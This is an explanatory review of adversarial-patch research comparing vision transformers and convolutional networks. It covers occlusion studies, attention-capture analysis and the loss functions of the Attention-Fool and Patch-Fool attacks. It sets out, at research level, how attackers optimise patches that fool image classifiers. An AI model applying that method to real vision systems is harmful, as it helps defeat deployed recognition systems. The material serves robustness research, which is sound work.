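# Do vision transformers resist adversarial patches better than convolutional networks?

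## What is an adversarial patch, and how do the two kinds of network read an image?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make a computer-vision model fail. The model may be a classifier, which gives a photograph one label, or a detector, which labels each object and marks where it is. Most of these models are convolutional networks or vision transformers. Convolutional networks, the standard choice through the 2010s, build their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, cut the image into squares and combine information from all of them in every layer.

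A patch covers only a small part of an image, so how a network combines parts of the image should affect how much damage the patch does. Researchers disagree about which kind of network is more robust. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) lists papers that found transformers more robust to attack than convolutional networks and others that found them at least as vulnerable.

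### The attack

Brown, Mané and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a convolutional network, labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, VGG16 changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence, though the banana was still in plain view.

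Most earlier attacks spread a faint change over the whole image. Take an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker looks for an altered image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small ε, so that a person notices nothing. A patch reverses the bargain: most pixels stay exactly as they were, and the few inside the patch can take any value. With a mask m that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) gives the attacked image as

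x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and δ holds the attacker's pixels. The patch *replaces* what was there. Some attacks fall in between: *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) describes one that adds noise inside a mask and aims to keep it hard to see. The same preprint notes that most research still concerns noise over the whole image. That research does not settle much about patches, since, as Brown and colleagues warned, a defense built for small changes may not hold against a large local one.

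An attacker usually chooses the patch's pixels by following the model's gradients. Lovisotto and colleagues fix the patch's position and start from random pixels. They run the model and compute a loss that grows as the model assigns less probability to the true label, then work out whether brightening or darkening each patch pixel would raise that loss. They adjust every pixel's value by one small step in the direction that raises the loss and repeat the cycle, often hundreds or thousands of times. The patch does not have to look inconspicuous.

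This procedure is a white-box attack because it needs the model's weights. The term "black-box" covers two different situations in which the attacker doesn't have them. In one, Brown and colleagues optimized a patch against four networks and tested it on a held-out fifth. In the other, PatchAttack, as described in *PatchCleanser* (2021), uses reinforcement learning to generate patches without access to the classifier's internals.

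A patch can also be made for one image or for many, and the two kinds differ greatly. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, first made each patch for a single photo and a single spot near a corner, where it covered about 2% of the pixels and none of the main object. These patches made Inception v3, a convolutional classifier, give a wrong label in 98% of trials, although this version allowed pixel values outside the range that a real image can have. Shifting a patch by a single pixel brought the original label back with high confidence.

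A universal patch is meant to work on many images. To make one, Karmon and colleagues drew a random photo and a random position at each optimization step, so that the patch could not rely on either. Brown and colleagues also varied the patch's size and rotation, and maximized the average log-probability of the target label over all these draws. The universal patches in *LaVAN* that used ordinary pixel values and covered 2% of the image caused an error in 78.9% of attempts on unseen photos. They produced the attacker's chosen label in 74.1% of attempts, and did so with at least 90% confidence in only 28.3%. The same patches can therefore have very different success rates, depending on what counts as success. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) later collected universal patches into a benchmark, so that researchers can test new models without optimizing patches themselves.

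A physical attacker would want a universal patch, because a sticker has to work in scenes that nobody has photographed yet. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, accordingly treats patches as the more practical attack in the real world. Whole-image noise can also work in physical attacks, since Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which printed adversarial images still fooled classifiers when the light and orientation changed. *Local Gradients Smoothing* therefore goes too far when it rules out such noise on the ground that camera angle, rotation and lighting destroy its effect. The sticker's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the rest of the scene. However, when Brown and colleagues tested their printed patch on a third-party recognition app, it had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

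Most direct comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks use the easiest case for the attacker, a digital, white-box patch optimized for one image. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) uses this case because, at its chosen patch size of 0.5% of the image, universal and black-box patches fool either kind of network too rarely to allow much comparison.

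### How a convolutional network combines an image

A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. A 3×3 filter multiplies a 3×3 neighbourhood of values by its weights, adds up the products and outputs one number. It then moves to the next neighbourhood and repeats this until it has covered the image. The filter uses the same weights at every position. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) stress in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* that the weights also do not depend on what the image contains.

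One such layer is very short-sighted. Depth fixes this. The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can influence it, and it grows as layers stack up: two 3×3 filters in a row cover the same area as one 5×5 filter, as *Vehicle Detection in Deep Learning* (2019) illustrates, and a third makes it 7×7. Networks speed up the growth by skipping positions. ResNet-50, whose layers He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, lay out, is a good case to work through:

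- The first layer applies 7×7 filters at every second pixel, which turns a 224×224 image into a 112×112 grid.
- Max pooling keeps the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood, again at every second position. The grid is now 56×56, and each unit depends on 11×11 pixels.
- Neighbouring units now sit four pixels apart, so each further 3×3 filter widens the receptive field by eight pixels. After the first group of blocks it measures 35×35.
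- Later groups shrink the grid to 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7, and the widening accelerates. By the end of the 14×14 group the receptive field is larger than the whole image.

So the usual shorthand, that convolutional networks are local and transformers global, is only true of the early layers.

The last step is global average pooling. ResNet-50 averages the 49 positions of its final 7×7 grid into one vector and computes the class scores from that vector. Each position has a weight of 1/49, about 2%, for every image. A patch cannot increase that weight, but it can make the values at the positions it reaches very large, so fixed weights alone do not limit the harm.

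### How a vision transformer combines an image

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer, a design from language processing, and applied it to images with as few changes as they could. Their vision transformer begins by cutting the image into tiles. For a 224×224 image and tiles of 16×16 pixels, that gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 tiles, and one tile is 1/196 of the image, roughly 0.5%. (The papers call these squares "patches" as well, which causes endless confusion in a literature about adversarial patches.)

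Each tile holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, counting the three colour channels. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector, called a token, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the tile's position. The sequence also includes a class token, which corresponds to no tile. This token combines information from the others, and the model predicts the label from its final state alone.

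The gathering happens through self-attention. In each layer, three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much the first takes from the second, and the value is what it takes. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which measures how well they match. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query, keeps these products from growing with d and gives the attention logits. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of these results for each token, so that each token's weights are positive and add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of all the values.

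If a token's comparisons with three tokens all give logits of 1, the softmax assigns each of the three a third of the weight. If one logit rises to 4, that token's share rises to 91% and the other two get 4.5% each. The shares therefore depend on the image, whereas in a ResNet's final average they are fixed. Attacks designed for transformers exploit this dependence.

The model runs several of these operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. The "Base" size has 12 layers with 12 heads each, tokens of length 768 and queries of length 64, so √d is 8. Between attention steps, a small network processes each token separately, so tiles exchange information only through attention. Any two tiles can do so from the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head gathers information. They found that in the lowest layers some heads already draw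 on most of the image, while others draw on nearby tiles.

A patch can also be aligned with the tiles, meaning that it covers one or more of them exactly. A 16×16 aligned patch lets the attacker control one whole token at the input and leaves the other 195 tiles unchanged. If the same patch is shifted eight pixels right and eight down, it covers a quarter of each of four tiles.

### The models that recur

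Experiments on this question draw on a fairly small cast.

- ResNet is the usual convolutional contestant. Its shortcut connections add a block's input to its output, which made networks of up to 152 layers practical to train.
- ConvNeXt is a later convolutional network. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, rebuilt a ResNet step by step along the lines of a transformer, with 7×7 filters and no attention.
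- ViT is the original vision transformer, which needed pretraining on very large image collections to do its best.
- DeiT has the architecture of ViT and a training recipe suited to less data, as *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) explains. Its small version has 22 million parameters against ResNet-50's 23 million, so the two often meet as a pair.
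- Swin restricts attention to local windows and shifts the windows so that neighbouring ones can exchange information, a design from *Swin Transformer* (2021).
- MLP-Mixer cuts the image into tiles like ViT but has no attention. It mixes the tiles with fixed learned weights, which makes it a useful control.
- DETR is an object detector that passes the output of a convolutional network through a transformer.

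Some networks share features of both families. Swin is a transformer with the locality of a convolutional network, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network whose first layer cuts the image into non-overlapping 4×4 squares, much as a transformer's does.

### How studies keep score

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report it on 2,500 random photos from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes. Because the photos are chosen at random, they include some that the model gets wrong even without an attack.

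To compute the fooling rate, Gu and colleagues first collect the P images that both models under comparison classify correctly. They then attack these images, count the Q images that one model now gets wrong, and report Q/P. Lower is better for the fooling rate, and higher is better for robust accuracy. Subtracting one from 100% does not give the other, because the fooling rate leaves out images that either model misclassified before the attack.

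The same attack on the same model can produce a fooling rate of 30% and a robust accuracy of 45%. In an invented example, a model classifies 75 of 100 photos correctly without an attack, and a rival model also gets 60 of those 75 right. The attack causes errors on 18 of the 60 shared photos, so the fooling rate, which counts only those photos, is 30%. It also causes errors on 12 of the other 15, which are harder. The model is still right on 45 of the 100 photos, so its robust accuracy is 45%. Subtracting the fooling rate from 100% gives 70%, well above the robust accuracy. Multiplying that 70% by the clean accuracy of 75% gives 52.5%, which is still too high because the shared photos were easier. A reader who compared "30% fooled" in one paper with "45% robust" in another could easily believe that they describe two models of very different quality.

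Both measures depend on the attack. A better attack might succeed where the one tested failed, so robust accuracy can only overstate how well a model would do against the worst possible patch. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a proof guarantees the correct label against every patch up to a stated size. The proof typically uses predictions on many partly covered copies of the image. Certified accuracy can only understate worst-case accuracy, because an image without a proof may still be safe. If a defended model has 50% robust accuracy and 20% certified accuracy on the same images and against the same set of allowed patches, its worst-case accuracy is between 20% and 50%.

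## Why were transformers expected to ignore local patches?

Transformers were expected to ignore local patches because self-attention can give a useless region almost no weight, whereas a convolution runs the same filters everywhere. Fu and colleagues question the view that transformers withstand local disturbances better because they focus on interactions across the whole image. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how transformers fail, also traces the early optimism to self-attention.

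### The argument

Spelled out, it runs as follows:

- Evidence from the untouched part of a photo is available to every token from the first layer on.
- Because attention weights depend on content, training can teach the model to give little weight to tiles that don't help it find the label.
- A patch occupies few tiles, and they don't help. The model will therefore give them little weight and classify the photo from the rest.

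If half of the 196 tiles are blank and each has an attention logit 3 lower than that of an intact tile, the softmax gives each blank tile about a twentieth of an intact tile's weight. The intact half then holds 95% of the total weight, whereas in ResNet-50's final average it would hold roughly half.

The comparison slightly overstates the transformer's advantage. A convolutional filter's weights are fixed, but its output still depends on the input, so a convolutional network can learn filters whose output for a blank region is close to zero. Only experiments can show whether either network learns to discount useless regions, and researchers began by testing blank ones.

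### Blacking out tiles

In 2021 Naseer and colleagues divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos into the usual 196 tiles and blacked out some of the tiles. This test, which they call PatchDrop, involves no attacker. With a random half of the tiles black, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the photos correctly. ResNet-50 classified only 0.1% correctly, the rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B still classified 37% correctly when only a tenth of the image remained.

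Random deletion might spare the object, so researchers also chose which tiles to remove. They ranked the tiles using the attention of DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels that tends to attend to the foreground. One test removed the tiles with the most foreground information, and a second removed those with the least. The percentages in these tests refer to information rather than area, and half of the foreground information can sit in a tenth of the pixels. DeiT-B, which scores 81.7% on intact photos, scored 75.5% with a random half missing. At the 50% level, it scored 68.1% in the first guided test and 71.3% in the second. The transformers beat ResNet-50 in both guided tests.

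Naseer and colleagues then compared each network's internal description of a photo before and after the deletion. They used the features just before the classification layer for ResNet-50 and the final class token for the transformers. With a quarter of the tiles black, the correlation between the two descriptions was 0.90 for DeiT-B and 0.32 for ResNet-50. With half of them black, it was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50. The attention maps of DeiT-B fit the argument in the deeper layers, which shifted attention to what was left, but the early layers gave more attention to the blacked-out areas.

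The black squares coincided exactly with the transformer's own tiles, which could have given the transformers an advantage, so Naseer and colleagues also shifted the grid, varied the size of the squares and blacked out single pixels. The transformers kept their lead, although ViT-L, the largest of them, lost a good deal of accuracy when the grid moved. The lead was larger when the squares matched the tiles or a multiple of them, and it shrank considerably when the image was divided into a coarse 4×4 grid. Alignment therefore explains only part of the lead.

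In one of their smaller experiments, a lack of information is a less likely explanation for ResNet-50's errors. They shrank each photo to 128×128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224×224 canvas, so the whole photo was still visible at lower resolution. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 about 5.4%.

### Black squares are not neutral

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) offers another explanation for the collapse: ResNet-50 treats the black squares as evidence of what the image shows. It labelled a partly blacked-out photo of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the pattern of squares. Across many photos with half of the tiles blacked out, its answers were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. These answers are reasonable for a network that has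 never learned that black squares mark missing content.

ResNet-50 can learn to tolerate missing tiles. When Jain and colleagues retrained it on photos with a random half of the tiles blacked out, its predictions became much more stable. The same retraining barely changed their transformer. Much of the 0.1% therefore reflects unfamiliarity with the mask rather than a limit on what convolutions can do.

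Jain and colleagues' comparison differs from the one in 2021 because, in their main tests, they deleted the transformer's tokens for the masked regions instead of showing it black squares. This is impossible in a convolutional network, whose filters need a complete grid. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) still illustrates the effect with masked photos that ResNet-50 gets wrong and transformers get right once the masked tokens are removed. This is a practical advantage for anyone who knows which tiles to delete. Certified defenses, for instance, use tolerance of missing regions in their proofs, but an undefended model has no information about which tiles a patch covers.

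Differences in training also complicate the original comparison. Naseer and colleagues list their plain ResNet-50 among models trained without augmentation, whereas DeiT's training recipe heavily alters its training photos. However, they also tested RegNetY, a stronger convolutional family, which beat ResNet-50. The small DeiT-T still beat every version of RegNetY.

The fairest test of this kind came two years later, in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023). Lee, Bargal and colleagues objected that earlier work relied on older convolutional networks and that real obstructions have their own shape and texture. They compared ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with Swin, a transformer, matching them in parameters and computation and closely matching their accuracy on intact photos. They replaced tiles in each photo with tiles from another photo instead of blacking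 them out. Swin lost less accuracy than ConvNeXt, and the gap widened as more tiles were replaced. They then trained both networks on such mixtures, with the labels mixed in proportion. ConvNeXt caught up with the ordinarily trained Swin, while Swin gained little from the new training. This fits the idea that transformers learn from ordinary training to discount out-of-place tiles, while convolutional networks need to be trained on them.

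Lee and colleagues answer the question of whether transformers handle occlusion better with "a resounding yes". Their own results with whole objects are more mixed:

| Test of ordinary models | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-S | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-out objects pasted onto ImageNet photos | 47.6% | 56.5% | 49.4% | 60.4% |
| Real objects photographed behind blocks or card | 40.4% | 41.9% | 48.4% | 44.3% |
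| Simulated scenes with an obstruction | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 20.5% |

The first row reports top-1 accuracy, and the other two report top-5 accuracy. Swin has a large lead on pasted objects, and training on mixtures hardly narrows it, raising ConvNeXt-T only to 48.9%. When the obstruction is part of the scene, the lead mostly disappears or reverses.

### Tiles with natural corruption

Gu and colleagues removed the difference in training. They trained ResNet-50 with exactly the same recipe as DeiT-small, and ResNet-18 with the same recipe as DeiT-tiny. They then took 10,000 photos that both networks of a pair classified correctly and damaged randomly chosen tiles with 15 types of natural corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at its highest severity. The fooling rates average over all types:

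| Corrupted tiles (of 196) | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96 | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| 160 | 43.4% | 22.1% | 56.4% | 35.8% |
| 196 (whole image) | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |

This is better evidence for the argument than the black squares are, because the transformers do better with the training recipe held fixed. The last two rows provide a possible reason. With 160 tiles corrupted, DeiT-small's fooling rate is 21 points below ResNet-50's. Corrupting the remaining 36 tiles raises ResNet-50's rate by only 6 points and DeiT-small's by 17, which roughly halves the gap. One would expect this if the transformer had been relying on the clean tiles. It keeps some advantage even on fully corrupted photos, so selective attention can't be the only reason for its lead.

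Gu and colleagues also mapped each model's attention. When corrupted tiles covered the main object, DeiT gave them less attention than the rest. When they lay in the background, they drew some of its attention, but most of it stayed on the object. ResNet's maps hardly differed from those for clean photos, so it seemed to treat corrupted tiles like any others. These maps are weaker evidence than the fooling rates, partly because the two models' maps were made with different methods. For ResNet, Gu and colleagues averaged the feature maps. For DeiT, they used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each tile contributes. Mondal and Jagtap note that this method leaves out other parts of the network, such as its skip connections, and often gives noisy maps for vision transformers.

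### From a useless region to a hostile one

So far the evidence supports the claim that transformers learn to discount useless tiles. The argument's last step is weak because it assumes that a transformer will discount the tiles under a patch just because they don't help identify the correct label. Attention weights depend on a tile's content, and the attacker chooses the content inside a patch.

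Occlusion tests replace part of an image with a black square, noise or a piece of another photo. The noise or photo may mislead the network by accident, but none of this content is chosen to mislead it. The tests therefore measure how the model handles typical content, whereas an attacker searches for the worst content. If each of the 768 numbers in a tile can take 256 values, there are about 10^1849 ways to fill it. A model could classify a photo correctly for all but a tiny fraction of these and pass every occlusion test, yet still fail against an attacker who follows the gradient to one of the exceptions. When Gu and colleagues optimized the pixels instead of corrupting them, the ranking of DeiT and ResNet reversed.

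Tolerance of missing content is necessary for robustness to patches, but not sufficient. An attacker can paint a patch black, so a network that fails when a certain region is black will also fail against some patch in that region. But this helps little in comparing the two kinds of network at the sizes that matter. The contrast between 70% and 0.1% appears with 98 tiles gone, while many patch experiments cover between one and four. Gu and colleagues found that corrupting four tiles hardly hurt either kind of network, so tolerance of missing content doesn't distinguish them at that size.

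Naseer and colleagues also tested the inference with a white-box attack. They used universal patches optimized to cause any error, and averaged the results of five runs over the ImageNet validation photos. The transformers resisted the patches better than ResNet-50, even when they had fewer parameters than it did. The paper shows the margin in a chart but gives no figures in the text. This result is direct evidence for the optimistic view because it comes from an attack rather than from occlusion. However, a universal patch is a comparatively weak attack because it can't exploit the particulars of any one photo, so a model may resist it and still fail against patches made for single images.

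The same experiment gives another reason to treat tolerance of missing tiles and resistance to patches as separate abilities. Naseer and colleagues also trained DeiT and ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which artistic restyling removes the original textures. These DeiT models still tolerated black tiles better than their ResNet counterpart, but patches hurt them significantly more than they hurt the ordinary DeiT models. Some of that extra harm may reflect general weakness, since the restyled version of DeiT-S classifies only 52.5% of ordinary photos correctly.

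### Claims about whole-image noise

Much of the early confidence in transformers' robustness came from studies that, as Gu and colleagues point out, mostly disturbed the whole image instead of adding a patch. But Lovisotto and colleagues include universal patches among the settings on which such claims were based.

Later work has weakened the whole-image claims themselves. Mondal and Jagtap conclude that many early comparisons were unfair because they compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. When studies matched size and training, as Bai and colleagues did, the transformers' advantage disappeared or reversed. Under strong gradient-based attacks, the robust accuracy of both kinds of network falls to nearly zero. Transformers have kept a clearer lead on naturally difficult images. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photos that classifiers tend to get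 wrong, Mondal and Jagtap cite an accuracy of 28.1% for a vision transformer and 6.5% for a comparable convolutional network.

Even if transformers resisted whole-image noise much better than convolutional networks, that would not show that they resist patches better. If each pixel may change by at most 8/255, a common limit, no tile can change by more than about 3% of the full range. Over 196 tiles, this adds up to as much change as completely rewriting six tiles, but the attacker can't concentrate it in one place, as a patch does. Whole-image noise also leaves no clean tiles for attention to favor, so a transformer that withstands it has not been shown to give a bad region little weight.

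## How can one patch capture a transformer's attention?

A patch captures a transformer's attention when its token has a high attention logit with most of the other tokens. The softmax then gives that token most of the weight in their averages, so the clean tiles contribute little. An attacker can try to cause this by choosing a tile's content.

### A softmax with one large logit

Take a ViT with 196 tiles and a class token, so 197 tokens in all. Suppose that in one head every query-key pair has a logit of 0, except that every query has a logit of s with the attacked tile. The attacked tile's weight is then

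e^s / (e^s + 196)

| Logit s | Weight of the attacked tile | Weight of the other 196 tokens together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 90.7% |
| 5.3 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 7 | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 0.9% |

Being outnumbered hinders the patch only slightly. The patch gets half of the attention weight when e^s equals the number of other tokens, which here means a logit s of about 5.3. A 384×384 image has 576 tiles, nearly three times as many, but the patch needs a logit of only about 6.4 to get the same share.

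In a real attention head, the other logits differ from one another. Adding the same number to all of a token's logits doesn't change its attention weights, so the patch's share of attention depends on how far its logit exceeds each of the others. If a query already has a logit of 4 with a tile that shows the object, the patch needs a logit above 4 to get more attention than that tile.

### What the other tokens receive

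In the first layer, an aligned patch that covers one tile can affect the other tokens only through the key and the value of its own token. For any other token i, the head's output is exactly

o_i = a · v + (1 − a) · r_i

where a is the weight on the attacked tile, v is the attacked tile's value, and r_i is the average that the head would have returned if the tile had not been there. With a at zero, the patch might as well be missing, which is the outcome that the optimistic argument predicts. With a at 0.5%, even an unusual value hardly moves the average. At 99%, the head returns almost the same vector v for every token, and that vector has about 195 times as much influence as it had at 0.5%.

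The model computes a token's key and value from the same vector with different matrices, so the attacker's pixels must give that one token both a key that matches many queries and a value that does harm.

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) analyze the same situation in transformers that are not under attack. They use "attention sink" to mean a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many queries. They prove that when one token receives nearly all the attention from every query and its value vector is not negligible, the head's outputs for all tokens are approximately multiples of one vector.

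The other tokens still keep their own content, because a transformer's residual connections add the head's output to what each token already contains. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) places these connections around both the attention step and the small network that follows it. A tile that shows a dog's ear keeps its own vector, with the attacker's vector added to it, but loses the information that the head would have collected from the rest of the photo. Gu and colleagues leave the residual connection out of their formula for the damage, which makes capture look more like a complete replacement than it is.

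Adding the same vector to every token preserves the differences between them, as Fesser and colleagues point out. But ViT then normalizes each token to a standard scale before the next attention operation, which can shrink those differences. If the shared vector is large, it makes up most of each rescaled token.

The class token matters most for the label. If the patch takes most of that token's attention, the token collects little evidence from the rest of the image. If the patch captures only one head, the other 143 heads of ViT-B could still carry clean evidence. But the damage spreads with depth. After the first layer, the clean tiles' tokens already contain some of the attacker's vector, which changes their queries, keys and values in the second layer.

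### What a patch does in a convolutional network

An attacker can't change a ResNet's fixed weights, so the patch has to rely on large values. Suppose one feature counts as evidence for "toaster" and equals 1 at all 49 positions of ResNet-50's final grid. If a patch raises it to 99 at a single position, the average goes from 1 to 3, which may well be enough to change the label. The evidence for the correct label at the other 48 positions keeps its full weight, so the patch has to outweigh it. In a transformer's softmax attention, the patch also takes weight away from that evidence.

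Convolutional networks have their own weakness here, because their averaging does not limit how large a value can get. In a transformer, a weighted average of attention values can never exceed the largest of them, and ViT normalizes the tokens before it computes the values. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, found that universal patches usually give convolutional networks deep feature vectors with very large norms. Clipping those norms made several convolutional networks more robust to white-box patches and kept satisfactory accuracy on clean images. *PatchGuard* (2020), a defense for networks with small receptive fields, relies on the similar observation that a patch that reaches only a few positions has to create abnormally high values there.

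A patch can dominate the output of a network without attention, as the toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues did. Attention gives attackers a second way to do this, but how much it helps them is still an open question.

### Why ordinary attacks underuse attention

An attack that only tries to raise the classification loss may not find this second route. Lovisotto and colleagues explained why in 2022 by differentiating self-attention. Call the token matrix X, the attention weights A(X) and the value projection W_V. One head then computes A(X) X W_V. X appears twice, so the product rule gives two terms:

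gradient = [ (∇A(X)) X + A(X) 1 ] W_V

where 1 is a matrix of ones. The first term describes how a change in the tokens alters the attention weights. The second describes how it alters the values while the weights stay as they are.

They divided the first term by the second, entry by entry, and took the median over tokens and heads. On a random photo, the first term was typically about 20 times smaller than the second in the first six layers of ViT and DeiT. When they repeated the measurement on 100 photos and all 12 layers, the ratio stayed at or below 0.08 through layer 8, then rose to between 0.10 and 0.47 in the last layer, depending on the model. The attention term is therefore much less negligible near the output than the factor of 20 suggests.

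The softmax example gives an idea of why the first term is small. If a is the attacked tile's weight, its slope with respect to its own logit is a(1 − a), which is close to zero when a is near 0 and again when a is near 1:

- Raising the logit from 0 to 1 increases the weight from 0.5% to 1.4%.
- Raising it from 5 to 6 increases the weight from 43% to 67%.
- Raising it from 10 to 11 adds about half a percentage point.

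An attacker who starts from random pixels is probably near the low end of the curve, where a slightly better key gains almost no attention. The curve gets steeper further along, but this is hard to detect from the gradient at the start.

The usual attack makes this worse because its fixed-size steps follow only the sign of the gradient. If one of two terms is 20 times larger than the other, it determines nearly all the signs. The attack therefore mostly searches for a harmful value and treats the attention weights as constants. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overestimated the robustness of transformers for this reason.

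"Underuse" is still more accurate than "ignore", because a small contribution at each step can add up over a long attack. Gu and colleagues optimized their patches for 10,000 steps on the classification loss alone, and those patches did draw attention. The ratio is also a median over tokens and heads, so a few heads may respond much more strongly.

### What makes capture easy

A patch may be able to capture attention even if an ordinary attack doesn't find out how. To study whether it can, Lovisotto and colleagues used artificial tokens whose d entries follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Each query is the token multiplied by −w, and each key is the token multiplied by w. The attacker may change every entry of one token by at most ε, and succeeds if at least 95% of the queries give that token an attention weight of 0.99 or more. The attack subtracts ε from each of that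 token's entries.

They searched for the smallest ε that works and found that it decreases with larger projection weights w, a higher dimension d, and inputs centered further from zero (a larger |μ|).

A short calculation shows where all three come from. Subtracting ε from every entry of the attacked token raises its logit with query j by w²ε/√d times the sum of token j's entries. That sum is about dμ, so the logit rises by roughly

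w² · ε · μ · √d

With w = 1, μ = 1 and d = 64, a change of ε = 1 raises the logit by about 8. Doubling only w makes the increase about 32, and quadrupling only d makes it about 16.

If μ is zero, the average rise is also zero, because the change brings the key closer to some queries and moves it away from others. Lovisotto and colleagues describe this geometrically. With uncentered inputs, the queries and keys form two clusters some distance apart. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from any one key, so moving the key that way makes it match every query better. When queries and keys are mixed together, no single direction brings a key closer to all the queries.

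Trained transformers appear to meet the conditions. Their attention heads have fairly many dimensions (64 in ViT-B). Their normalization layers usually include learned shifts, which move the inputs away from zero. Separate biases for queries and keys have a similar effect.

Lovisotto and colleagues measured the size of the weights by the largest singular value of W_Q W_Kᵀ, the matrix that turns a pair of tokens into a logit. This value is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

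| Layer | Untrained ViT-B or DeiT-B | Trained ViT-B | Trained DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 60.96 | 175.28 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 22.67 | 65.86 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.76 | 54.19 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 5.88 | 44.95 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 4.91 | 29.36 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.83 | 28.72 |

Training evidently makes some directions far more powerful, especially in the first layer, where the attacker controls the token most directly.

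The table can't be used to rank the models by vulnerability, though. DeiT-B's singular values are about three to eight times those of ViT-B, yet DeiT-B better withstood the attack that Lovisotto and colleagues built on this analysis. A large singular value means that some change to a token would move the logits a lot, but an attacker may not be able to produce that change with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the resulting token may not have a harmful value vector. The artificial experiment avoids both difficulties because its attacker edits the token directly and only needs to attract attention.

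### Rewarding logits or rewarding weights

If the classification loss does too little to increase attention to the patch, an attacker can add a loss that rewards that attention directly. Two groups did this in 2022, one by rewarding the attention logits before the softmax and the other by rewarding the attention weights after it.

Attention-Fool, the attack of Lovisotto and colleagues, uses the logits. For head h of layer l, write B_ji for the logit between the query of token j and the key of token i, and let i* be the attacked token. The loss for that head is the average over all n queries:

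L_hl = (1/n) Σ_j B_ji*

The attacker maximizes L, a measure of how strongly each attention head attends to the patch. To combine the heads, Lovisotto and colleagues use a smooth maximum, log Σ e^L, first over the heads in a layer and then over the layers. They reasoned that a plain average might favor small changes in many heads over the complete capture of a few, but in their tests the average worked about as well. A hard maximum, which follows only the most affected head, was usually worse.

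A second version of the loss counts only the class token's query. The attack adds either version to the classification loss, which still pushes the model toward a wrong label.

Patch-Fool, the attack of Fu and colleagues, uses the weights. For layer l it adds up the attention that the attacked token p receives from every token i in every head h:

J_l = Σ_h,i a_p(l, h, i)

The attacker maximizes the classification loss plus 0.002 times the sum of the attention losses J_l over the layers. These two goals can conflict, because the pixels that attract the most attention may not be the ones that cause an error. When the gradient of a layer's attention loss points against that of the classification loss, Fu and colleagues subtract the opposing part.

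The choice matters because the gradient of a loss on the weights has to pass through the softmax, whose slope is a(1 − a). Such a loss therefore has the same weakness that it was meant to fix. In the example with 197 tokens, raising a logit from 0 improves a weight-based loss at a rate of only 0.005 per unit of logit for each query. If the tile already gets little attention and its logit is −3, the rate is about 0.00025. A loss on the logits improves at a rate of 1 in both cases.

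Lovisotto and colleagues tested the two losses with the same patch position and replaced Patch-Fool's Adam optimizer with their own. DeiT-B's robust accuracy was 52.9% under the weight-based loss and 13.1% under the class-token version of the logit-based loss. Changing the optimizer may have weakened Patch-Fool, so the size of this gap is less certain than its direction.

Logits cause a different problem because their scale varies between heads. If one head has much longer queries and keys than another, the smooth maximum follows the head with the largest logits. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore rescale the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1. Without this step, adding the loss left ViT-B with a robust accuracy of about 80%, whereas the classification loss alone brought it down to 3.1%.

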